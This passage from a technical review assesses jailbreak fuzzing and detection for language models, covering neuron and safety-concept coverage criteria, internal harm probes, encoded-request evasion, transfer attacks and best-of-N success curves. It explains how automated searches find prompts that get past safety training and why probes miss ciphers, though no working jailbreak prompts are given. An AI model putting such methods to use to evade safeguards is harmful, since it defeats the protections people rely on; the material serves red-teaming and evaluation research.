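A jailbreak differs from an everyday question in what it asks for and how it is written, and either difference could raise neuron coverage. Replacing 500 everyday requests with 500 plain harmful ones left coverage almost unchanged, while replacing them with jailbreaks raised it by 10.7 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the jailbreak templates.

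Harmful content may still have a small effect of its own. When Zhou and colleagues added the 500 plain harmful requests, the number of top-k patterns rose by only about 370 on each model, which suggests that the set contained repeats. Repeated requests add no coverage, so 500 different ones might have raised it somewhat more.

Results from the models without safety training also suggest that the style of jailbreak prompts raises neuron coverage. Jailbreaks raised coverage most on Pythia, by 24 per cent, although Pythia has no trained refusals for a jailbreak to defeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain why jailbreaks raise coverage more than plain harmful requests on such models. They also suggest that harmful subjects activate different stored knowledge, but that would apply to plain harmful requests too.

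Zhou and colleagues continued to measure coverage while the models wrote the first tokens of their replies. On the three larger models, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases narrowed during these tokens. If coverage reflected harmful behaviour, one might expect the gap to widen as a harmful answer took shape. Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the greater variety of larger models' outputs, but one would also expect it if coverage mainly reflected the form of the request.

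The study did not directly test whether style alone explains the increase in coverage. It could have done so by putting harmless questions into the same attack templates and checking whether they raised coverage as much as the jailbreaks did.

The same gap affects its best-known result, a jailbreak detector with an average accuracy of 93.61 per cent across OPT, Llama 2 and Pythia. The detector counts the attention neurons that a request activates in each block of a model, and a small neural network classifies the request from those counts, of which there are only 12 for OPT. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 2,500 everyday requests and 2,500 jailbreaks, then tested it on six sets of prompts, four of them from sources not used in training. It far outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

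The detector clearly distinguishes the jailbreaks from the ordinary questions in these tests, but it may do so by their style. It was most accurate, at 95 per cent, on OPT, which has no safety training. On Pythia it wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the 817 ordinary questions from an unfamiliar source. None of the six test sets consisted of harmless requests in unusual formats, which are the obvious candidates for false alarms.

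The detector would be hard to use on ordinary traffic, even where it was more accurate. On Llama 2, it caught 97 per cent of jailbreaks from the same source as its training data and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of everyday requests. If one request in a hundred were a jailbreak, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues did control for unfamiliar input but studied a different kind of failure. They tested seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, NLC, its variant NLC+, and causality-aware coverage, which counts the connections through which one neuron influences another. Varying the thresholds and section counts gave 11 configurations.

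The models date from 2018 to 2023 and include BERT, T5 and Llama 2 7B. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned them for six tasks. Four involve classifying text: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of a review, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation.

The classification experiments began with 5,000 test examples that the model classified correctly and used two altered versions of each. One version had small changes to characters or words that made the model answer wrongly. The other had similar changes that did not affect the answer. In one example, the typo "Htow" for "How" did not change the model's verdict on a pair of questions, but "medicwne" for "medicine" reversed it.

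Harmless noise raised neuron boundary coverage about as much as error-causing examples did, so a rise in coverage is weak evidence of errors. Adding one set of error-causing examples raised boundary coverage on Llama 2 from 45 to 67.5 per cent. Across models of Llama's type, which generate text one token at a time, error-causing examples raised it by an average of 22.1 percentage points and noise raised it by 21.6. On models of T5's type, noise raised it slightly more than error-causing examples did.

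Ren and colleagues report that the extra coverage from errors, beyond that from noise, was only 0.32 per cent. Their results section also gives an average of 0.28 percentage points per comparison, but the difference between the two figures hardly matters. Summed over all comparisons, noise raised coverage by 2.757 and errors raised it by 2.849, so altering the text at all accounted for about 97 per cent of the increase seen with errors.

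The small remainder is probably not all due to chance. Ren and colleagues tested 26 comparisons for statistical significance, and errors produced a significantly larger increase in 16 of them, although each test used only five samples. The largest gap was in neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 on Llama-type models, where noise added 1.9 points and errors added 4.1. Today's chatbots are mostly of this type, so a strict threshold might do better on them than the overall average suggests, though it would still count a good deal of harmless noise as added coverage.

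These failures were mostly task errors on older models, not jailbreaks. Misjudging a review's sentiment because of a misspelling doesn't involve overriding safety training, and the mechanism may be quite different. Ren and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which text planted in the input gives a model unwanted instructions, as fundamentally different from the noise-like changes they studied, and leave it to future work. Their results therefore leave open whether coverage helps find jailbreaks, but they do show that a rise in coverage after adding failures is poor evidence of its usefulness unless researchers also measure the rise after adding similar inputs that don't fail.

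### Coverage and variety

Coverage did much better as a measure of how varied a test suite is. Ren and colleagues compared a suite of 5,000 different examples with two less varied suites, one the same size and one larger, made by repeatedly altering a small subset of those examples. A good measure should rank the original suite first, even above the larger one. Coverage ranked the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC and NLC+, or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that every suite scored close to 100 per cent.

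A second test varied the balance of categories, for example positive and negative reviews. On BERT, with a threshold of 0.75, 2,500 examples from one category gave neuron coverage of 59 per cent. Adding 2,500 more from the same category raised coverage to 67.5 per cent, while adding 2,500 from another category instead raised it to 83 per cent. The expected order held in 30 of 33 configurations.

A tester could therefore use coverage to check whether 5,000 prompts are 5,000 different tests or many slight variations on a few. Zhou and colleagues similarly used it to separate paraphrases from jailbreaks. They treated a prompt as redundant if it raised neuron coverage by less than the average paraphrase did, and this rule sorted 84 to 91 per cent of prompts correctly, depending on the model. But a varied suite doesn't necessarily find failures, since a thousand harmless questions on different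 subjects would also have high coverage.

### Coverage as a guide for a fuzzer

A criterion that barely distinguishes errors from noise might still help a fuzzer choose what to mutate next. Ren and colleagues tested this with 1,000 seeds and 10,000 generated inputs for each method. The mutations replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words.

| Method | Inputs that caused a classification error |
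|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

In Ren and colleagues' tests, guiding the search with all three criteria raised the error rate from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, which means the fuzzer found 29 per cent more errors. These counts match the gain of 4.56 per cent reported in the abstract, which is in percentage points, but not the 3.35 per cent reported in the introduction. Neuron coverage alone added 15 errors in 10,000 inputs, which could easily be chance. On translation and summarisation, inputs mutated under the guidance of all three criteria lowered a standard score for output quality by 10.65 per cent, compared with 7.11 per cent under random mutation.

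This seems at first to conflict with the noise comparison. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that a weak signal can add up over many rounds, as the fuzzer keeps discarding inputs that activate nothing new and building on those that do.

The guided fuzzer may have found more failures simply because its changes could accumulate. It returned successful mutants to its pool and mutated them again, while the random baseline, as Ren and colleagues describe it, mutated the original examples. An example with several changes is more likely to confuse a model than an example with one. Its meaning is also more likely to have changed, in which case a different answer may not be an error. A baseline that returned randomly chosen mutants to the pool would show how much of the gain comes from coverage.

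It is also unclear how much time guidance adds. On the classification tasks, the search took about 265 seconds with all three criteria and 97 with neuron coverage alone, but Ren and colleagues give no time for random mutation. At its error rate of 15.89 per cent, random mutation would need about 12,900 inputs to find 2,045 errors. If measuring coverage takes longer than running the 2,900 extra inputs, random mutation is the better choice.

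Zhou and colleagues ran a small jailbreak experiment with a fairer baseline. They ran two searches on Llama 2 that started from the same kind of seeds and built on their own earlier prompts, but one chose the prompt that raised coverage most and the other chose at random. In the fifth and last round, the coverage-guided search had 32 successes and the random search had 12. This is the most direct evidence in either study that neuron coverage can help testers find safety failures. However, the experiment used only five seeds, one older model and 250 prompts per method, and Zhou and colleagues call it a preliminary exploration. The coverage-guided search may also have favoured longer or stranger prompts, which might succeed more often for reasons unrelated to coverage.

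### Why the noise control matters for encodings

An encoded request is likely to raise neuron coverage whether the model refuses, misreads or answers it. Its characters, tokens and often its length differ from those of ordinary text, and all of these affect the network's activations. A fuzzer that rewarded new coverage would therefore keep collecting strange encodings, including many that the model can't read.

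In Ren and colleagues' comparison, noise that altered only a few letters or words produced nearly all of the increase in coverage. Encoding changes much more of the text, so even less of the increase may be due to real failures. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak templates also altered the text far more than a paraphrase does, and they had no harmless counterpart for comparison.

For encodings, a control like Ren and colleagues' would need two sets of requests in the same encoding. Harmless requests would show how much coverage comes from the encoding itself, and harmful requests that the model understood and refused would show how much comes from harmful content when the safeguard holds. Only coverage beyond both could be a sign of the failure. Suppose 500 successful encoded jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by 15 per cent, and the harmless and refused requests each raised it by 14 per cent.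 The 15 per cent increase would look like Zhou and colleagues' result, but at most one point of it would be related to the failure.

Such a test would also need an oracle that separates refusals from misunderstandings, as Maddula's four labels do. Otherwise, requests the model could not read would be counted as successes or refusals and distort the comparison. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues ran such a test on encodings. Ren and colleagues recommend that future criteria amplify the activity associated with errors and suppress the response to noise, which would mean weighting neurons unequally.

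## Can signals tied to safety guide testing better?

One way to weight neurons unequally is to measure only a model's safety representations, the directions in its internal values that track harmful content. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of such coverage criteria. (Zeming Wei, the first author, is not the Wei of *Jailbroken*.) It requires coverage to stay about the same when a tester adds harmless prompts or paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, and to rise when the tester adds jailbreaks that work.

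### From harmful prompts to concepts

RACC starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories of a benchmark. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records its hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes on to the next, at four middle layers. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. RACC keeps 64 directions per layer and treats each as a concept. The score of a prompt *x* on concept *j* is

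f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ is the average hidden state of the calibration prompts and v_j is the direction. A score of zero means that the prompt matches the average calibration prompt along that direction, which doesn't make it harmless.

Six criteria turn these scores into coverage. The first three in the table treat concepts individually, and the others look at combinations.

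| Criterion | What it measures, with the settings of the main tests |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of concepts on which at least one prompt scores above 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of concepts that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of score ranges reached, with ten ranges per concept |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that are the nearest cluster for at least one test prompt |
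| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of concept pairs on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 for both |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with at least one test prompt nearest to them but more than 8 units from their centre |

Suppose that a toy model has only two concepts, weapons and fraud. The threshold is 5 for both single concepts and pairs, and each concept has four score ranges between 0 and 10. A tester sends five prompts, one after another:

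| Prompt | Weapons score | Fraud score | Feature coverage so far | Intensity coverage so far | Pairwise coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about weapons | 8.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Paraphrase of it | 7.7 | 1.2 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Request for a recipe | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Harmful request about fraud | 1.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Jailbreak involving both | 6.0 | 7.0 | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

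The paraphrase adds no coverage, as intended. The recipe doesn't raise feature or pairwise coverage, but it does raise intensity coverage because no earlier prompt had a low weapons score. Cluster coverage has a similar weakness because every prompt counts toward its nearest cluster, however distant. The effect should be small in a large suite, where earlier prompts will usually have filled the low ranges and reached most clusters.

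### How RACC compares with neuron-level criteria

Wei and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the benchmarks SorryBench (more than 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands in 10 categories). They started with a suite of plain harmful prompts and either added other prompts or replaced part of the suite with them. The table gives the change in coverage relative to the original suite, averaged over the models. The RACC figures are also averaged over RACC's six criteria, and the neuron-level figures over the five criteria that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

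| Change to the suite | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neuron-level | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts added | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases added | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts added | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Jailbreaks added | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| Paraphrases swapped in | −7.0% | −0.6% | −8.3% | +6.7% |
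| Harmless prompts swapped in | −4.9% | +16.8% | −9.6% | +30.4% |
| Jailbreaks swapped in | +3.3% | +1.6% | +11.3% | +0.7% |

RACC's main advantage is that harmless prompts raise its coverage very little, whereas they raised the average across neuron-level criteria more than jailbreaks did. The increase varied widely among those criteria, though. Plain neuron coverage barely changed because the original suite had already activated about 99 per cent or more of the neurons at the chosen threshold. Most of the increase came from the two top-k criteria and TensorFuzz coverage. Fixed thresholds cause the same problem for RACC on Qwen, where the original suite had already reached at least 99 per cent feature and pairwise coverage.

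RACC meets the other two requirements less well. On ORBench, paraphrases raised it more than half as much as new harmful prompts did, although Vicuna wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. On SorryBench, jailbreaks raised it only modestly more than plain harmful prompts did, and the two increases were nearly equal when Vicuna was the model tested.

The paper's tests of other settings cast further doubt on whether jailbreaks raise RACC's coverage more than additional plain prompts do. The paper states that they did so consistently and substantially for the individual criteria, but in its results for Vicuna, jailbreaks raised coverage less in 21 of 24 comparisons and more in only one. Some of these comparisons repeat the settings of the main test. On ORBench, jailbreaks raised intensity coverage by 12.5 per cent and plain prompts by 7.4 per cent in the main test, but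 the figures in the later test were 1.1 and 5.2 per cent. The result may depend heavily on which prompts are in each suite.

RACC seems useful for sorting prompts. Wei and colleagues made pools in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless instructions, and ranked batches by how much coverage each would add. On SorryBench, halfway through the ranking, the share of valid prompts was 75 per cent with RACC's individual criteria and 25 per cent with the neuron-level ones. A random order would give about 50 per cent, so the neuron-level criteria were worse than no guidance. In a second test, 70 per cent of the pool was failed jailbreak attempts. Halfway through, RACC had selected between 110 and 115 successful attempts on average, and the neuron-level criteria 89. Both tests rank existing prompts, so they don't show whether RACC would help a fuzzer generate new ones.

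### The calibration set decides what can be covered

All the calibration prompts are harmful, and subtracting their average removes much of what they have in common. The 64 directions therefore describe how harmful prompts differ, which is largely in subject. Wei and colleagues examined five of the first ten directions on Vicuna and found that the highest-scoring prompts were about deception, harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

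A harmless question on one of these subjects might also score highly. The experiments didn't test this, because their harmless prompts were everyday instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the ORBench prompt that added the most to pairwise coverage was a question about protecting user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 concepts, which covered 276 pairs, though its wording is harmless.

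The choice of calibration prompts also limits what RACC can detect. Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two of ORBench's ten categories, then measured suites of 100 prompts, with each suite drawn from two categories. Coverage was 10 per cent lower when one of the suite's categories was missing from the calibration set, and 25 per cent lower when both were. They take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that a tester who explores a kind of harm missing from the calibration set gets a lower score than one who stays within the categories it includes. The grid of risk categories and attack styles had a similar limitation.

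Within the calibrated categories, RACC scores increase with variety. With all ten categories in the calibration set, 100 prompts from ten categories scored 52 per cent higher than 100 prompts from two. The neuron-level average rose by only 1 per cent.

A larger calibration set helps up to a point. With 10 prompts, jailbreaks raised coverage less than paraphrases did, but 20 prompts restored most of the expected order. Even 100 prompts are few for estimating 64 directions, and the later directions may reflect the peculiarities of individual prompts. Tracking only 64 directions could also miss activity that matters, because *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that harmful content in versions of Llama 3.1 70B was detectable along each of about 100 independent directions.

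Internal signals can also reflect phrasing instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar datasets but often failed on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of one probe for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5 to 29 per cent on HarmBench. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. The probes still labelled between 63 and 92 per cent of these prompts harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent.

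These failures may not fully carry over to RACC, which reads the same kind of hidden states but doesn't train a classifier. More varied data may also reduce the problem. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on each of 13 benchmarks, leaving that benchmark out of training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50 per cent is guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe scored 81 per cent on HarmBench, and 91 per cent when an added instruction asked the model to classify the input. Across the benchmarks, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

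### Novelty or closeness to failure

Coverage measures whether a test reaches something new, while a fitness signal measures how close it comes to a failure. In the "bad!" function from software fuzzing, each correct character both reached new code and brought the input closer to the crash. With a language model, a test can do one without the other. Suppose the tester in the two-concept example sends another request about weapons, and the model only just refuses it. A coverage-guided fuzzer would discard the request because it covers no new concept, but a fitness-guided fuzzer would keep it as a promising seed. The fitness-guided fuzzer might then use all its tests on weapons and never test fraud.

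Xu and colleagues' fuzzer, NeuronFuzz, guides its search with a fitness score between 0 and 1. It selects neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests and combines their activations into the score. A lower score suggests that the prompt is closer to getting past the safeguard. The score is available once the model has read the prompt, so the fuzzer needs a full response only to check a likely finding.

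To choose the neurons, Xu and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests inside the same surrounding text. This works similarly to Ren and colleagues' noise control, because a neuron that responds only to the unusual text responds equally in both cases. They then sorted 4,000 test prompts into ten groups by score and compared the groups' success rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between score and success rate was −0.96, where −1 means success always rose as the score fell. The correlation was weaker, at −0.44, when they chose the neurons using only plain requests.

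NeuronFuzz found at least one successful jailbreak for 76 to 100 per cent of 100 harmful requests, depending on which of five open models it tested. On GPT-OSS 20B it succeeded on 96 per cent of requests, compared with 48 per cent for the best of four existing methods. Two judge models labelled every response, and people settled disagreements.

Using the score to measure closeness explains only part of that lead. In a comparison of variants with different feedback on GPT-OSS 20B, the variant using success-or-failure labels made discoveries for 4 per cent of requests, and the one using the internal score did so for 21 per cent. The full system reached 99 per cent in this longer test because it also used the score in another way. None of these experiments measured whether the fuzzer explored a wide range of failures.

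The same score can also be used to detect jailbreaks. Harmless prompts usually scored near 0 and openly harmful ones near 1, while successful jailbreaks often fell in between, so the detector flags intermediate scores. On three models, it caught 88 per cent of successful jailbreaks on average while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of other prompts. If jailbreaks were rare, most of its alarms would be false, as with Zhou and colleagues' detector.

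### What happens when the request is encoded

Internal signals can track the content of an encoded request only if the model decodes it. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, probes did little better than guessing on ciphers the model could not read. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each cipher, using encoded conversations and lessons in its rules. With the probes unchanged, AUROC rose to 96–99 per cent, close to the plain-text level.

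A related test with ordinary languages fits this explanation. Probes trained only on English scored 99.9 per cent on English and 99.7 per cent on other languages, which the model could already read. But all of this evidence comes from one small model and mainly concerns biological harm.

A model's ability to decode a cipher may not always be enough for a probe to detect harmful content in it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also used models that had learned ciphers through fine-tuning, but its probe trained on plain text detected harmful content poorly in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding examples from a single cipher family to the probe's training improved detection sharply. When the training included several families, the probe detected 99.5 per cent of harmful prompts in a cipher from a family it had not been trained on.

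Several differences between the two studies might explain the disagreement. The 2025 probe used only the last token at one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, while the later probes combined many layers and tokens. The 2025 models had also learned to give harmful answers in the ciphers, which may have changed how they represent harm.

RACC has a problem with encoded requests whether or not the model can decode them. If the model can't decode a request, the request's concept scores don't reflect its content. If the model decodes it fully, the scores should resemble those of the plain-text version, and RACC will treat the request as a paraphrase. In the toy example, a readable encoding of the weapons request would again score about 8 and 1 and add no coverage, even if the model answered it after refusing the original. Ignoring paraphrases makes sense when the tester wants a variety of harms,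 but it hides the differences that matter when the tester wants a variety of encodings. RACC's cluster boundary criterion might instead count an encoding as new coverage simply because it produces unusual hidden states. Wei and colleagues did not study encodings, so these are predictions from the formulas.

When a harm score is used as a fitness signal, a low score could mean that the prompt is close to getting past the safeguard or that the model can't decode it. A fuzzer that searches for low scores could therefore collect unreadable text, much as a keyword rule mistakes misunderstandings for jailbreaks. Checking a full response would expose the error, but only after the fuzzer had used part of its budget on a useless seed. Checking comprehension at every step would lose much of the time saved by not generating responses.

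### The need for access to the model

Like neuron coverage, RACC and NeuronFuzz need access to a model's internal values. Wei and colleagues tested RACC on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and left much larger ones as an open question.

A tester without access to the target model's internals can search for jailbreaks on an open model and then try them on the target. Xu and colleagues tested this approach with prompts developed on two open models. Without further changes, the best prompt template succeeded on an average of 70 per cent of requests across eight other open models and 44 per cent across six models accessed through commercial interfaces. The commercial results ranged from 17 to 85 per cent, so a low rate may mean either that the target is robust or that the open model was a poor substitute for it.

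Neither paper shows that coverage measured on one model predicts coverage or failures on another. Signals from a substitute model would also miss encoded content that the target can decode but the substitute cannot.

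## How can fuzzing campaigns be compared, and when is testing enough?

Whatever signal guides a fuzzer, its attack success rate depends on the query budget. If every attempt has an independent 7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.07)^N

If each attempt independently has a 7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 30 per cent in five attempts and 84 per cent in 25. Two papers that report success rates of 7 and 84 per cent may therefore have measured the same weakness with different numbers of attempts.

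Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The attack with the higher rate sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. The other sampled only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1 per cent chance per attempt would produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time.

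### Success as a curve

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect each other, but neither is usually true. Some requests are much harder than others, and an average doesn't show the difference. The table shows three imaginary models, each with a 7 per cent success rate on the first attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
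|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% for every request | 7% | 30% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 14% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 7% | 26% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% for 7% of requests, zero for the rest | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect on Llama 2 when they varied how randomly the model picks its words. The average success rate per attempt stayed at about 20 per cent in most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly from almost zero for others, and that small increase makes a large difference over 49 attempts.

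Fuzzers also violate the assumption that attempts are independent, because they build on earlier successes. The chance of success may rise as the search improves or stall when a fuzzer keeps mutating a poor seed, and no formula based on the first attempt can predict these changes.

A tester can instead report a curve showing the share of requests with at least one success after each number of attempts. Curves for different attacks can cross. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack that makes random changes to letters with one that uses a trained model. On GPT-4.1 mini, the random changes did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained model.

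Measuring a long curve takes many attempts, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. The obvious method applies the independence formula to each request's observed success rate. Its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too low. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the method predicts that it will never succeed. But if its true chance of success were one in 200 per attempt, it would have a 61 per cent chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000.

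Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that can place many requests near zero without setting them to exactly zero. For large *N*, this gives

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C / N^α

where C and α come from fitting the distribution to the data. With α at 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts would cut the share of requests that still resist by a factor of 2.5. The average error fell to 1.66 points. The method still treats repeated attempts on the same request as independent, so it suits repeated sampling better than a fuzzer that learns from its results.

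### What a fair comparison needs

Software testers had similar problems comparing fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found a flaw in every evaluation. The study also used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. On one program, a single run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs, and a single run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone who had compared only those two single runs would have wrongly concluded that AFL performed better.

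The choice of seed file also affected the results. When Klees and colleagues started with a small valid file instead of an empty one, AFLFast's lead on the same program disappeared, with medians of 24 and 23 crashing inputs. With three other seed files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24 hours.

These recommendations have had limited effect. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that many still ignored the advice on statistical tests. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers but could not fully support the claims.

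A fair comparison of fuzzers for language models would need:

- the same requests, all of them clearly harmful
- the same version of the target model
- the same sampling settings
- the same judge, with its error rate checked for each model and each attack
- the same query budget, with results reported at several points along the way
- the total cost, including any other models the fuzzer uses
- repeated runs, with the spread between them
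- a random-search baseline.

Repeatedly sampling responses to unaltered requests can be a surprisingly strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88 per cent and most stayed below 60. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

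Some of those requests were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. This probably raised the baseline and would have inflated the rates for the jailbreak methods too.

The seven fuzzers described earlier meet only some of these conditions. All their papers state a query budget, but the budgets, requests and judges differ. Query counts also leave out some of the computation, such as running the second model that TriageFuzz uses and the one that rewrites GPTFuzzer's templates.

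LLM-Fuzzer's tests come closer to the standard, with repeated runs and a comparison with random seed choice, which JBFuzz's tests also include. That comparison shows how much the selection rule helps, but not how much the whole fuzzer gains over resending the plain request, because a fuzzer that chooses seeds at random still has good seeds and mutations. The most useful comparisons are reruns under shared conditions, such as Shen and colleagues' test of GPTFuzzer at two budgets.

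### A thousand successes may have one cause

Counting successful inputs can greatly exaggerate how many weaknesses a fuzzer has found. Klees and colleagues showed this with cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled programs. They reran the inputs that crashed it on versions with later bug fixes. Inputs that stopped crashing the program after the same fix shared a cause. AFL counts a crash as unique if the input takes a new path through the code. Nine fixes resolved all 57,142 crashes that were unique by that rule.

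Testers can also group crashes by stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. This worked better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16 per cent of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one input from each group could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug.

A jailbreak leaves no stack trace to help testers identify its cause. A fuzzer's 1,000 successful prompts may all be rewordings of one template that exploits a single gap in safety training. Testers can group the prompts by wording, technique or encoding, but prompts that look different may exploit the same gap, and the same encoding may get past a filter in one case and the model's safety training in another. The nearest equivalent to Klees and colleagues' method would be to correct one weakness and see which prompts stop working. However, further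 safety training usually changes many behaviours at once, so prompts that exploit different weaknesses might stop working together.

The number of distinct failures also depends on how finely testers divide them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures in about 1,000 coding-agent sessions into 538 categories. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a collection of about 300,000 errors on maths problems sorted into only 15 to 20 categories. Neither set concerns jailbreaks, but a report of "50 distinct jailbreaks" would be equally hard to interpret unless it also explained how the jailbreaks were grouped.

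### When attacks become more alike

An automated attacker's prompts may become more repetitive as it improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied this with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and the defender was a smaller model, Phi-4-mini. The attacker earned a reward only when a classifier judged an attack successful. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and then trained the defender to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava ran the experiment three times, starting from the same two models each time.

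Tava measured diversity by having the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests that were not part of its training. Another model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. The share of diversity retained is this average divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Tava decided in advance to count a run as less diverse if this share and its whole 95 per cent confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective.

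| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After round 12, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

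The success rates are measured against the original defender, so changes to the defender during training don't affect them. All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. By then the attacker could succeed on all 26 requests within eight attempts, so the attack success rate at that budget would have been 100 per cent and would not have shown that the attacks had become less varied.

According to automated labels, hypothetical or fictional framing grew from 14 per cent of successes in the first three batches of training attacks to 63 per cent in the last three. Disguised requests, a category that includes encodings, fell from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. A campaign that rewards only success may therefore almost stop testing encodings. If it does, finding few encoding failures is weak evidence that few exist.

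Part of the measured loss arose because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tended to be closer together on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the loss to about 30 per cent, and none of the three confidence intervals then lay wholly below 0.75. Tava also looked at intermediate results before deciding when to end training, which can make the intervals too optimistic. The cause of the narrowing remains uncertain because Tava did no comparison run with a fixed defender or a reward for variety. The narrowing is consistent with Goel and colleagues' experience with GPTFuzzer, whose templates often succeeded on the same requests.

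### Estimating what the tests have missed

A tester who has stopped finding new failures may have found nearly all of them or may only be repeating old tests. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because a sample may miss the rarest ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to software fuzzing by treating each test as a caught animal and each behaviour of the program as a species.

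The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If *n* tests have produced f₁ behaviours that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next test shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

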